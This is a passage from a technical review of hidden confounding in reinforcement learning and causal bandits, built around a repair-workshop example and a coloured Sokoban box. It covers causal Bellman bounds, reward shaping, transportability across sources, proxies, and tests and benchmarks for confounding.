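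V̄(s) = max_x { P(x | s) · [R̃(s, x) + γ · E(V̄(s′) | s, x)] + P(not x | s) · [b + γ · max_s′ V̄(s′)] }

Here P(x | s) is how often the recorded actor chose x in state s, R̃(s, x) is the average recorded reward, and b is the largest possible reward. E is the expectation over the recorded transitions. The equation uses the recorded rewards and transitions when the actor chose x, and otherwise assumes that x would have earned the largest reward and led to the best state.

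With γ = 0 and b = 1, this reduces to the upper bounds from the workshop. The bound is 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 1 = 0.86 for overhauls and 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.60 for patches. The value of the state is the larger of these, 0.86. The best achievable rate is 0.78, and a learner that treated the logged rates as the true effects of the actions would estimate 0.50.

Juliani and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a single solution from any starting values, because each round multiplies the difference between any two sets of values by at most γ. The solution is never below the true optimal value if every action occurs in every state of the record.

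This upper bound can be far above the optimal value. Because the equation takes the maximum over actions, one action that the recorded actor hardly ever took is enough to give a state almost the highest possible value, even if the record contains plenty of data on the other actions. The extreme case is a robot whose motor settings can take any value in a range. Each exact setting then has probability zero, and the equation gives V̄(s) = b/(1 − γ) for every state, which is valid but uninformative.

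#### What shaping preserves when the potential is poor

Juliani and colleagues use the upper bound to guide the agent's exploration by reward shaping, which adds rewards during training to make a task easier to learn. In potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, the designer assigns each state a potential φ(s) and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves to a lower one. Over n steps, the discounted sum of the extra terms is

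γⁿφ(s_n) − φ(s_0)

because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term vanishes over a long enough run if φ is bounded, and in a task that can end, the designer sets the potential of the end state to 0. What remains, −φ(s_0), depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if φ is completely wrong.

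This makes shaping a safer use of confounded data than copying the recorded actions or relying on their average rewards. If misleading data give a good state a low potential, the agent is penalised for entering that state but receives a corresponding bonus when it leaves. A poor potential can still slow learning by directing exploration to the wrong places, and an agent with limited training time may then finish with a worse policy than it would have found without shaping.

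#### From the equation to a robot

Because the exact equation is useless for continuous actions, the algorithm relies on several approximations:

- It averages over the recorded actions instead of taking the maximum, on the assumption that the recorded actor was competent.
- It replaces the probability P(x | s) with the density of a fitted Gaussian distribution.
- For the action not taken, it uses a nearby state predicted by a learned model, instead of the best state anywhere.
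- It limits every value to the largest recorded reward divided by 1 − γ.

A density can be greater than 1, and the two weights in the equation no longer have to add up to 1. The proof of the upper bound therefore doesn't cover the trained network. The theory also assumes that the environment draws a new hidden value at every step, whereas the experiments hide quantities such as a joint angle, which carry over from one step to the next.

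The guarantee about shaping may also have a gap. The appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99 for the agent but 1 for the shaping term. If the experiments used these settings, the shaping terms don't cancel completely, and the agent receives about 1% of the scaled potential for each state it visits. A bad potential could then change which policy is best, though the effect is probably small because the scaling factors were 0.1 or less.

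#### Eighteen tasks with missing sensors

Juliani and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots and on a robotic hand. They created 18 tasks by hiding one or more measurements from the agent, while the recorded data came from actors who saw them all. The agents learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The comparison included potentials from CQL and T-REX, two methods that ignore confounding, and an unshaped agent with a memory. A score of 1 equals the best result of the unshaped agent without a memory.

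| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, unshaped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAC with CQL potential | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SAC with T-REX potential | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SAC with a memory, unshaped | 1.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SAC with causal potential | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The clearest improvement came in Hopper, a one-legged robot, when the agent couldn't observe the angle of its thigh joint. With all its sensors, the robot scores around 3,300. With this angle hidden, the agent averaged 1,450 without shaping and 2,762 with the causal potential. When all four joint and torso angles were missing, shaping made no difference (305 and 304).

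The causal potential beat the unshaped agent's average in 15 of the 18 tasks, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The mean of 1.29 depends heavily on one Hopper task with four missing measurements, where the score rose from 372 to 1,442 with a standard deviation of 1,449. Without that task, the mean would be 1.14. Juliani and colleagues also tried four strengths of causal shaping for each robot and used the one that performed best, which gives the method a small advantage over the unshaped agent. The median gain of about 9% seems a fairer summary than the mean gain of 29%.

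The CQL result fits the argument about poor potentials. In theory that potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but agents that used it performed 15% worse on average after the same amount of training.

The agent with a memory did better than the causal potential in six tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 7,939 without observing its forward velocity, compared with 1,103 for the causal potential. This may be because memory lets an agent estimate a missing velocity from successive positions. But the agent with a memory did badly on the more complex robots, and none of the tested agents combined memory with causal shaping. A designer whose robot lacks a sensor should probably try memory first, since it needs no recorded data.

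### Records from a different environment

So far the log and the target task had the same mix of machines. Suppose the learner moves to another plant, where 90% of the machines have grinding bearings. Overhauls succeed 36% of the time there and patches 14%, but the lower bound on the patches' success rate computed from the old log is still 40%.

A learner that clips its index to this bound values patching at 0.40 or more however often patches fail, while its index for overhauls settles near 0.36. In the long run it patches almost every machine, and each repair is 22 percentage points less likely to succeed than an overhaul. An ordinary UCB learner with no records would have found that overhauling is better.

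Park and Lee's 2025 paper opens with a medical example of the same problem. A designer has data from Houston about a blood-pressure drug and wants to treat patients in Boston, where a hidden factor such as diet is differently distributed. In Houston the favourable outcome occurs in 60% of patients with the drug and 40% without it, but in Boston the rate with the drug is only 30%. (These figures don't follow from the printed formula for the outcome. They do follow if the outcome depends only on blood pressure, and the rate without the drug in Boston is then 70%.)

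#### Combining several sources

Park and Lee use transportability theory to work out what carries over to the target. They assume that the designer knows the causal diagram and can list every variable whose mechanism may differ between each source environment and the target. As in the test for edits, a switch points to each of these variables. If a hidden cause changes, every variable it affects needs a switch. In the workshop, the share of grinding machines affects both the technicians' choices and the outcomes, so a designer who added a switch to both would see that the old bounds don't apply at the new plant.

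Sometimes the answer is in no single source but follows from several together. In one of Park and Lee's examples, the first source differs from the target only in how a variable A arises, and provides purely observational data. The second differs only in how C arises, and provides experiments that set both A and C. The effect of A on the reward y in the target is then

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_{b,c} P¹(c | a, b) · P²(b, y | do(a, c))

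The first source shows how C responds to A and another variable, B, and the second shows how B and the reward behave when A and C are fixed. Each term comes from a source whose relevant mechanism matches the target's.

If the sources don't determine a term, the method bounds it the same way as the workshop's success rates. It adds the part known from the data to an unknown part, which could be anything from zero to the whole remainder.

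*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) also gets bounds by comparing sets of actions. A learner that can't set some variable in the target can do no better than it could if it were able to set that variable. In one example, an agent that can set an intermediate variable earns at most 0.55, and one that can't earns at most 0.525. A laboratory experiment on that variable could therefore provide a ceiling of 0.55 for a learner in the field, as long as the experiment's result transfers to the target.

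#### Results and later corrections

The 2025 paper tests the method on three small bandit problems with yes-or-no variables. It measures regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, over 50,000 rounds and 1,000 runs. Both learners in the table consider only actions that could be optimal according to the causal diagram.

| Problem | Regret without source data | Regret with bounds from sources |
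|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.2 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 220.8 | 85.3 |
| 3 | 173.6 | 95.7 |

In the first problem, the learner discarded two of four actions before it started, because the source data came from two experiments, one that set a variable B to 0 and one that set it to 1. Data from the first showed that one action's reward was at least 0.8325, and data from the second showed that the rewards of two others were at most 0.794 and 0.796. The argument that a single log can't eliminate an action doesn't apply to data from separate experiments.

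The 2026 paper corrects the assumptions behind the bounds on individual terms and replaces the published index, regret guarantee, and measurements. It also acknowledges that the ceiling from less restricted actions was not shown to have caused the improvement in the original second problem. The basic idea of transferring bounds survives these corrections, but the figures in the table are best treated as preliminary. The new regret guarantee still requires the transferred bounds to be valid, which they were not for the learner at the new plant.

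### Learning without trials in the target task

A bandit learner can find out by trial whether an uncertain action is good, and so can afford to be optimistic about it. In medicine, trials may be too dangerous. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, address this case. They combine transportability with additional variables that help to correct for the hidden confounder:

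- An instrument influences the action but affects the outcome only through the action. In the workshop, a shortage of spare parts might force technicians to patch machines they would otherwise overhaul.
- A proxy for grinding might be the oil temperature.
- A negative control is related to the hidden variable but has no causal link to the action or the outcome of the kind that would interfere with the comparison.

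The method looks for a bridge function, which assigns values to a proxy so that their average reproduces the effect of the hidden variable. A small example shows how this works. Suppose that the technicians overhaul 90% of grinding machines and 10% of quiet ones, and that the log includes oil temperature and vibration. Each of these is high in 80% of grinding machines and 20% of quiet ones, and they have no other connection. Among overhauled machines with strong vibration, 74% run hot and 36% of repairs succeed. Among those with weak vibration, 41.6% run hot and 68.4% succeed. Let h be the value for a hot machine and c the value for a cool one. They have to match the success rate in both groups:

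0.74h + 0.26c = 0.36

0.416h + 0.584c = 0.684

The solution is h = 0.1 and c = 1.1. These aren't probabilities, so a value above 1 is allowed. In the whole workshop, 32% of machines run hot, so the weighted average is 0.32 · 0.1 + 0.68 · 1.1 = 0.78. This is the true success rate for overhauls, calculated without any record of the grinding.

The same bridge function works at the new plant, where 74% of machines run hot. Its average there is 0.74 · 0.1 + 0.26 · 1.1 = 0.36, again the true rate. The learner needs temperature readings from the new plant but no repairs. The function carries over only if grinding affects the temperature and the outcome of each repair in the same way at both plants.

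The calculation would fail on the original technicians' log. They overhauled every grinding machine and no quiet ones, so vibration makes no difference among the overhauled machines, and the two equations become one equation with two unknowns. Liao and colleagues rule out such cases with completeness conditions, which require the available variables to contain enough information about the hidden one.

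After estimating the target's rewards, the method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all estimates compatible with the data. This pessimism keeps the learner away from actions that look good only because the sources contain few examples of them. Liao and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. The bound depends on the quantity of data, their coverage, and the difference between sources and target. For one-step problems with simple linear models, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. The version for sequences also assumes Gaussian transitions and linear models. Liao and colleagues report that numerical experiments support the approach, but the guarantees depend on the assumptions about instruments and proxies.

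### Demonstrations with a different mix of hidden cases

The recorded data may also include actions but no rewards. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2022), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where an expert's demonstrations leave out part of what the expert saw. The learner can observe this missing context when it acts, but its distribution may differ from when the expert acted.

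Suppose that the learner at the plant where 90% of machines grind can hear the grinding and tries to imitate the original technicians, whose log shows that they patched 80% of machines. To match this proportion, the learner must patch 80 of every 100 machines, but only 10 of those 100 are quiet. At least 70 of the patches then go to grinding machines, which the technicians would always have overhauled, so the learner breaks their rule even though it patches as often as they did.

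Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the hidden context can shift arbitrarily, imitation is possible in some settings of this kind and impossible in others. When the learner also receives a reward, they give a way of sampling the demonstrations that corrects for an unknown shift, and prove that it converges to an optimal policy. In the plant, a learner rewarded for successful repairs would soon find that patching grinding machines is a mistake, if it tried some overhauls.

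### Which assumptions can be checked

To compute the simple bounds, a designer mostly needs to count how often the actor took each action and how often it succeeded. Because the log is finite, these frequencies are uncertain. In a log of 1,000 repairs, for example, the 40% lower bound for patches has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Park and Lee's 2026 paper treats the source probabilities as exact, so a designer should widen the bounds to allow for sampling error. The causal Bellman equation also uses the largest possible reward, which the designer can usually get from the reward function.

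It is much harder to check whether the hidden variable has the same distribution in the log and the target. Park and Lee warn in the same paper that matching observed distributions don't prove that the underlying mechanisms match. Two plants could have the same overall success rate even though one has worse machines, because its technicians are better. A designer without outcomes from the target has to rely on knowledge of how the two environments work.

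A learner that can act in the target environment can partly check the bounds against its own results. At the new plant, a success rate near 14% over a few dozen patches would be enough to show that the lower bound of 40% is wrong. But if an upper bound is too low, the learner may never try a good action, and so never see results that contradict the bound. It would be sensible to reserve a few trials for actions with low upper bounds, and to drop the bounds for all actions if any one bound proves wrong.

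The data can also only partly test the assumptions behind instruments and proxies. The log can show whether a shortage of parts changed the technicians' choices, but not that the shortage had no other effect on the machines. Completeness concerns an unrecorded variable, so the data can't confirm it directly, though nearly identical equations, like those from the original technicians, are a warning sign that it may not hold.

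The designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording what the actor saw, which is easy when the actor is a program or a robot with extra sensors. Even if the learner will never see that information in use, the designer can then calculate each action's success rate for each hidden value and average the rates, weighting each by how common that value is in the target setting. This requires examples of every action for every hidden value. The workshop's technicians never overhauled a quiet machine, so recording the sound in their log would explain the low success rate of overhauls, but they would have to overhaul a few quiet machines to learn how well overhauls work on them.

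## Finding confounding when the causal diagram is unknown

Li and colleagues' test for edits needs a causal diagram, which designers often don't have. They generally can't find hidden confounders by analysing existing records from a single environment, as the workshop's log shows.

A second workshop could produce the same log even if none of its machines had grinding bearings. Its technicians would pick one machine in five at random for an overhaul, and the true success rates would be 30% for overhauls and 50% for patches, the same as in the original log. Overhauling every machine would succeed 78% of the time in the first workshop but 30% in the second. A statistical test that uses only the log can't distinguish the two workshops.

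For any log of observations, actions and outcomes, the same construction gives an environment without hidden confounding that reproduces the log exactly. The environment draws an observation with its recorded frequency, then an action as often as the actor took it after that observation, then an outcome as often as it followed that observation and action. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) mentions a method that does detect confounding in one dataset, but the method has to assume that all the relationships are linear.

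Any further information has to come from outside the log, and the most reliable source is an experiment. If a coin toss determines which repair a few dozen machines get, about 78% of the overhauls will succeed, compared with 30% in the log, and the difference shows that the logged data are confounded.

A trusted proxy can also help detect confounding. Suppose the less rigid technicians, who overhaul 90% of grinding machines and 10% of quiet ones, have a log that includes the oil temperature. They overhaul 50% of the hot machines but only 15% of the cool ones, and overhauls succeed on 36% of the hot machines and 68% of the cool ones. If the designer knows that nobody looks at the temperature and that heat doesn't affect a repair, hidden factors must connect the temperature to both the choice and the outcome. This doesn't prove confounding, though, because two unrelated faults could both heat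 the oil, one that the technicians notice and another that spoils repairs.

### Setting a variable and letting it arise

A designer with a simulator can experiment freely and can check an edit without a diagram. The check compares the average reward after the same observation and action in two conditions, one where a variable took its value naturally and one where the designer set it:

E[Y | s, V = v, do(x)] against E[Y | s, do(V = v, x)]

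V is the variable, v its value, x the action, s the rest of what the agent observes, and Y the total later reward. Li and colleagues used the rules of the game to calculate these averages for the Sokoban box. A designer who doesn't know the rules can estimate the averages.

1. Run the target task until the box is next to the goal and happens to be yellow. Push it and record the reward.
2. Run the task again until the box is next to the goal, whatever its colour. Paint it yellow, push it and record the reward.
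3. Repeat both steps and compare the averages.

Pushing a naturally yellow box earns 10 every time. Painted boxes average −5, with a standard deviation of √(100 − 25), or 8.66. After 30 pushes, the standard error of the mean is 8.66/√30, about 1.6. The gap of 15 between the two conditions is more than nine times that standard error.

The phrase "whatever its colour" in step 2 matters because if the designer saved the game only when the box was already yellow and then "set" it to yellow, the hidden variable would be 0 every time and the two averages would agree perfectly.

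The gap is harder to detect when the colour is an unreliable signal. In the next table, each condition has 30 pushes, and r is again the probability that the colour matches the hidden variable.

| r | Mean, naturally yellow | Mean, painted yellow | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −5 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | −5 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | −1.25 | −5 | 3.75 | 2.4 |

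At r = 0.7, 30 pushes would fail to reveal the gap about two-thirds of the time. Missing it does no harm here, because pushing a yellow box loses reward in both tasks.

A gap doesn't prove that the source task is misaligned, either. If the hidden variable is 1 only a quarter of the time, pushing earns less with the colour fixed but is still the best action. So the designer should also test the other actions and check whether fixing the colour changes which one is best.

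The same comparison also works for an edit to something the agent can't see, using the reward measured after each observation and action in the two tasks. Setting the hidden variable itself to 0 is harmless and would pass this check, but the graphical test rejects it.

#### What the comparison misses

The test covers only the situations its runs reach. An agent that never brings the box to the goal earns −0.1 per move whether or not anyone paints the box, so even a thousand of its games would not reveal the confounding. An agent trained on misaligned source tasks is likely to behave this way, so the designer must use a different policy for the test or place the box next to the goal by hand.

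Detecting delayed effects can take many runs. Suppose an edit changes a reward 400 steps later by 1, and every step in between adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total reward has a standard deviation of 20. The designer would need about 6,300 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The later rewards also depend on what the agent does after the tested action, so a result for one policy may not hold for another.

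Testing edits one at a time can miss confounding when two cues reveal the same hidden variable. Suppose the box also hums at a low pitch when the hidden variable is 0 and at a high pitch when it is 1. If the designer paints the box yellow and compares only cases with a low hum, every push earns 10, as in the target task, so the colour looks safe to edit. The hum also looks safe if the designer tests it the same way. But a generator that fixes both colour and hum removes all information about the hidden variable, and the average falls to −5. The designer should therefore test the combination of edits that the generator will make.

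Checking many variables also produces false alarms, on average about one for every 20 harmless variables tested at a 5% significance level. The comparison can reveal only hidden causes that exist in the simulator. If the programmer left out a confounder that exists in the real building or clinic, setting a variable in the simulator will give the same result as letting it arise, even though the results would differ in reality.

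### Records from many sites

A designer without a simulator may still have records from many places. Karlsson and Krijthe show that differences between places can reveal hidden confounding even if nobody ran an experiment at any of them. Their examples are groups of hospitals or schools that serve different populations.

Suppose that a company runs many plants and that the share of grinding machines varies among them. Take two machines from the same plant, i and j. If nothing hidden affects both the choice of repair and its outcome, then once we know how the technicians repaired machine i, their choice for machine j shouldn't help to predict whether the repair of i succeeded. With a hidden confounder it does help, because an overhaul of j suggests a plant full of grinding machines. Karlsson and Krijthe's first theorem states that, under their assumptions, there is hidden confounding exactly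 when

T_j is not independent of Y_i, given T_i, X_i and X_j

T is the treatment, Y the outcome, and X the recorded variables already known to affect both.

Suppose 20% of machines are grinding in half of the plants and 90% are in the other half, and all technicians overhaul 90% of grinding machines and 10% of quiet ones. When machine i gets an overhaul, that repair succeeds 32% of the time if machine j also got one and 41% if j got a patch.

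The theorem requires that all sites share one causal diagram and that the outcome doesn't affect the treatment. It also requires that the mechanisms vary independently from site to site. For instance, a plant's preference for overhauls must be unrelated to how well its repairs work. Finally, it assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the diagram implies it, not because of a numerical coincidence. Only one mechanism has to vary between sites, either the treatment rule or the distribution of the hidden variable.

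The original technicians' policy violates faithfulness because they overhaul every grinding machine and no quiet one. Every overhauled machine in their log was grinding, so overhauls succeed 30% of the time at every plant, and knowing what happened to machine j doesn't help predict whether another machine's overhaul will succeed. The test would therefore miss the confounding with any number of plants, even though the confounding is as strong as it could be.

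#### Procedure and results

The test picks two records from each site and checks for the dependence across sites, so its sample size is the number of sites. It repeats this with new pairs of records and combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms.

Karlsson and Krijthe treat the repeated tests as independent, which seems too optimistic because the tests all use the same sites. If the few plants in a sample that prefer overhauls happen to have better spare parts, every pair of records will reflect that coincidence, and combining many tests will make it look significant. This matters less with more sites, and the paper's check for false alarms with varying outcome mechanisms used 500.

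In that check, the false-alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%. A simpler test, which flags any difference in outcomes between sites after the same treatment, raised more false alarms as the sites' outcome mechanisms diverged. In other simulations, stronger confounding and more sites made detection more likely.

Karlsson and Krijthe also built a partly artificial dataset from records of twin births in the United States, with states as the sites. They became less likely to detect confounding as they adjusted for more recorded confounders, even though others remained hidden. Combining more than 50 tests brought no clear benefit.

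They suggest a cautious reading, in which a positive result means hidden confounding, dependent mechanisms or both, and a negative result means no hidden confounding. Their reading of a negative result isn't cautious enough, because such a result may also come from having too few sites, or from technicians like the original ones.

The test also applies to only one treatment and one outcome. To use it on an agent's log, a designer would have to test each step separately and include the earlier history in X, and the test loses power as X grows.

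### Relationships that hold in every environment

Differences between environments can also help an agent decide which parts of its observations to trust. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020), the agent trains in several environments that share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards but present them differently, for instance with different background colours. The idea is that causes predict their effects the same way in every environment, while spurious correlations may change between environments.

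Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Each observation determines the underlying state. This is the "block" in the title, since the possible observations divide into separate blocks, one for each state.
- Given the current observation, the parts of the next one are independent of each other. This excludes a hidden cause that affects two of them at once, like the human activity that links brightness and traffic in Ding and colleagues' example.
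- Each environment differs from the others through an intervention on a single observed variable.

When the observation is a list of variables with linear relationships, one method works backwards from the reward. It uses invariant causal prediction, a statistical procedure from 2016, to find variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment. Then it searches for the variables that predict those, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. The search has to go beyond the direct causes of reward because the agent's objective includes later rewards. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting future rewards also requires both velocities.

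In a test with three variables, the third was a copy of the second's previous value with added noise. Using three training environments, the method correctly kept only the first two variables. When Zhang and colleagues set the third variable to new values, a predictor that used only the first two made no error, while an ordinary linear predictor trained on all three made large errors. However, the search time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 variables have more than a million possible subsets.

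For images, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to divide each observation into a part shared across environments and a part specific to one environment. A second network tries to recognise the environment from the shared part, and the first learns to prevent this. In Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, the researchers trained the method on two background colours and tested it on two others. It predicted what would happen next more accurately than a model trained on the pooled data, but not when it had only one training environment, because a single background doesn't show what can vary.

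In another experiment, agents learned to swing up and balance a pole. Their inputs included the true state and extra copies of it, which were multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. Only the true state was slightly noisy, which encouraged agents to use the copies. In a test environment with a factor of 3, agents trained with the new method lost much less performance than ordinary ones.

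#### Invariance and the coloured box

These results depend on the first assumption, and the Sokoban game shows what can happen when it doesn't hold. Suppose a designer supplies two environments, the original game and an edited version with the colour fixed to yellow, and records pushes made without regard to colour. Pushing a yellow box earns 10 on average in the original and −5 in the edited version, so colour fails the invariance test. If the learner ignores colour, a push earns −5 on average in both. The invariant rule is therefore never to push the box in, which is the same wrong rule the learner would get from the edited version alone.

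The method correctly finds that the link between colour and reward is unstable, but the data from the two environments don't show which remedy is right. If the unstable variable is a distraction, like a background, the agent should ignore it. If it is a useful proxy that an edit has made unreliable, the designer should drop the edit and let the agent keep using it. To choose between these, the designer has to know which environment resembles the target task and whether the agent can do without the variable there.

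Other work tries to identify what has changed when a new task arrives. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an agent learns a model of its environment and a small set of numbers that describe what is specific to each task. If adjusting these numbers is enough to predict the new task well, the method treats the change as a shift in existing variables, such as a new background in CoinRun. If the prediction error stays high, the method adds new variables, such as one for a kind of enemy the agent has never met. It then removes the variables that the current task doesn't need.

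Yang and colleagues prove that their model can recover the underlying variables and the task-specific numbers under certain conditions, though the proof for the numbers covers only linear transitions. They also assume that the observations and rewards contain enough information to reconstruct the underlying state. This assumption fails for the Sokoban box once its colour is fixed.

### When one training task harms another

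A designer can also measure the harm directly, by checking whether training on one task makes a learner worse at another. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, do this in meta-learning, where a model practises on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. Their tasks involve classifying images or predicting numbers, and none uses reinforcement learning. To measure how task i affects task j, they compute

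ratio = (error on j after training on i and then j) / (error on j after training on j alone)

A ratio above 1 means the first task did harm. The experiment used 400 image tasks, 300 for training and 100 for testing. The ratios were calculated partway through training with MAML, a widely used meta-learning method. The effects became more positive as training went on, but some pairs of tasks always had ratios above 1.

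Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to "task confounders", features that matter for one task and that the model also uses for another. They support this with a theorem about two yes-or-no tasks with no relevant features in common. Unless the two labels agree exactly half the time, the best joint classifier gives some weight to the other task's features. (The paper calls this condition a correlation different from 0.5, but the number makes sense only as a rate of agreement.) With limited training data, the same happens even when the rate is exactly half.

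This is confounding in the loose sense, since the features of one task are correlated with the labels of another without causing them. Relying on this correlation helps while it lasts but does harm on new tasks where the labels are no longer correlated.

#### The proposed correction

To address confounding, MetaCRL learns a list of factors that describe the data and trains a network to estimate how relevant each factor is to each task. Penalties keep the factors distinct and limit how many are selected for each task. To make sure the selected factors are causal, MetaCRL adjusts them on one part of each task's data and checks them on the other. This assumes that causal factors predict equally well in both parts.

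That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Both subsets of the data come from the same task, so a misleading feature that always appears with the label in that task will pass the check. For example, splitting the ordinary CoinRun levels into two halves would not reveal that the coin and the end of the level are different goals.

MetaCRL did improve accuracy, raising MAML's from 33.2% to 41.6% on a standard image benchmark with five classes and one example of each. The better of two competing add-ons reached 39.7%, which is within the margin of error of MetaCRL's result. The difference was clearer on 300 tasks that Wang and colleagues had selected because of negative transfer. MetaCRL added between 3.6 and 6.2 percentage points to four meta-learning methods on these tasks, while the competing add-ons changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. So there is better evidence that MetaCRL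 reduces negative transfer than that it finds causes.

The ratio could be useful in reinforcement learning even without MetaCRL. A designer could train one agent on a source task and then briefly on the target task, and train another on the target task alone for the same brief period. The designer would then compare their rewards on the target task, using a difference rather than a ratio because total rewards can be negative. An agent that has learned never to push the yellow box would do badly. But this method requires several training runs for each source task, and the designer has to be able to train on the target task, which the curriculum was meant to make easier. A bad result also doesn't establish that confounding is the cause, since ordinary forgetting or a poor starting policy can do the same damage.

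### Disagreement between learned models

Cho and colleagues' causal misalignment score doesn't require separate training runs for each pair of tasks. To compute it, their teacher trains four groups of ten neural networks. Two groups learn to reconstruct the state and the action from a compressed description, and the other two predict the next state and the reward. The networks in a group start out different and become similar where they have seen enough data, so the standard deviation of their outputs indicates how unfamiliar a task is. The score of a task c is a weighted sum of these disagreements:

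CM(c) = Σ_i w_i · disagreement_i

The teacher adds this score to the agent's total reward on the task and passes the sum to Currot, which chooses tasks that are both unfamiliar and manageable.

As a check, Cho and colleagues trained the networks on one robot task and tested them on versions with larger blocks, stronger actions and larger rewards. Disagreement about states, actions and transitions rose steadily with the size of the change. Disagreement about rewards showed no clear trend, which they attribute to random actions rarely earning rewards.

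In Point Mass, where the agent steers a point through a narrow gate, their method reached an average return of 6.17 (± 0.08) over ten runs, compared with 5.6 (± 0.34) for plain Currot. But for this task they set the weights for states, actions and rewards to zero. The score that produced the improvement therefore measured only uncertainty about the next state, a common exploration signal that doesn't depend on causal analysis.

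The results for a two-legged walking robot were mixed. On terrain with many impassable obstacles, the new method peaked at 130.6 partway through training but finished at 101.9, below Currot's 123.6. Those figures come from only three runs.

#### Why a low score doesn't make a task safe

Cho and colleagues assume a deterministic environment without hidden variables, and they list unobserved confounders among the conditions they haven't tested. In the Sokoban game, their score would be misleading in two ways.

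First, networks can agree and still be wrong. If half of the yellow boxes in the training data came from the original game and half from the version with fixed colours, a push would earn 10 in the first half and −5 on average in the second. Networks trained to minimise squared error would all predict 2.5. They would agree almost perfectly, so the score would be low, even though the correct actions in the two tasks are opposite.

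Second, the score is high for any unfamiliar task, whether or not it is aligned. A distant starting position and a newly fixed colour can both cause disagreement, and the teacher prefers such tasks if the agent can manage them. "Misalignment" here means that the agent hasn't learned the task well yet, whereas in Li and colleagues' work it means that the agent can learn a wrong rule from the task. A teacher could use both ideas, first removing unsafe edits and then choosing unfamiliar tasks from those that remain.

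### Benchmarks with built-in confounders

To compare methods fairly, researchers need environments with a known, deliberately added confounder. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues included eleven such environments in their December 2025 survey, along with algorithms meant to handle them. Their first three studies concern misleading inputs, hidden variables and recorded data.

| Study | What misleads or is hidden | Ordinary agent | Causal agent | Help given to the causal agent |
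|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three versions of CartPole | Eight extra inputs that signal the best action in training and become noise in the test | 15, 23, 14 | 500, 487, 347 | A list of the four relevant inputs |
| B: two bandits, a grid game and blackjack | A variable that stays fixed for each episode and determines the best behaviour | 74.7 on average | 98.7 on average | The true hidden value, as a label during training |
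| C: dosage, pricing and advertising | A trait of the patient or customer that the recorded actor misjudged | 0.43 on average | 0.71 on average | A proxy that closely tracks the trait |

In Study A, the ordinary agents earned between 416 and 490 while the extra inputs still worked, so their collapse in the test shows how completely an agent can rely on a shortcut. The test doesn't show that the causal agent can recognise a shortcut, because its designers had removed the extra inputs beforehand.

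In Study B, the causal agent learned to infer the hidden variable from the episode so far, and did slightly better on average than an agent that was given the true value. An inferred value cannot be more accurate than the true one, so the difference must come from chance or from how the two agents trained. In the easier bandit, each of the 12 steps includes a hint that is right 65% of the time. A majority vote over the 12 hints would be right about 85% of the time, so the reported accuracy of 100% must also depend on other information, such as the rewards.

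The agents in Study B choose their own actions, so their difficulty is partial observability rather than confounded data. An ordinary agent with memory might therefore have solved the same tasks without labels, but the study compared the causal agent only with an agent without memory and the one that received the true value.

Study C does use confounded records, but the causal agent learns by imitating the recorded actions, with the proxy as an additional input. The comparison shows that the proxy is valuable, but not that the method corrects the actor's errors, since an imitator copies them. The records were also used to predict a policy's reward. Using the proxy cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.20, but the correlation between predicted and true rewards was still only about 0.17.

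Study D changes only the visual appearance of a car-racing game and a pendulum task. Brief further training in the new conditions raised the score from −43.0 to −13.1 in the car-racing game and from −1,227 to −1,101 in the pendulum task. The survey lists two other adaptation methods as baselines but reports no results for them, so the improvement may come from the extra training alone.

These studies, like Li and colleagues' experiments with a supplied diagram, measure how well an agent handles a confounder that someone has already identified. Ding and colleagues' eight tasks are closer to what a designer without a diagram faces, but they also measure the agent's reward, not whether a method has found the confounder.

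A benchmark for detection would also need environments without confounding, because otherwise a method that always reported confounding would get a perfect score. The original Sokoban game and the version in which the colour itself determines the reward would make a simple pair. A good method with access to the simulator should flag fixing the colour to yellow only in the original game. If the method has only records of ordinary play, it should report that they are not enough to determine whether there is confounding.
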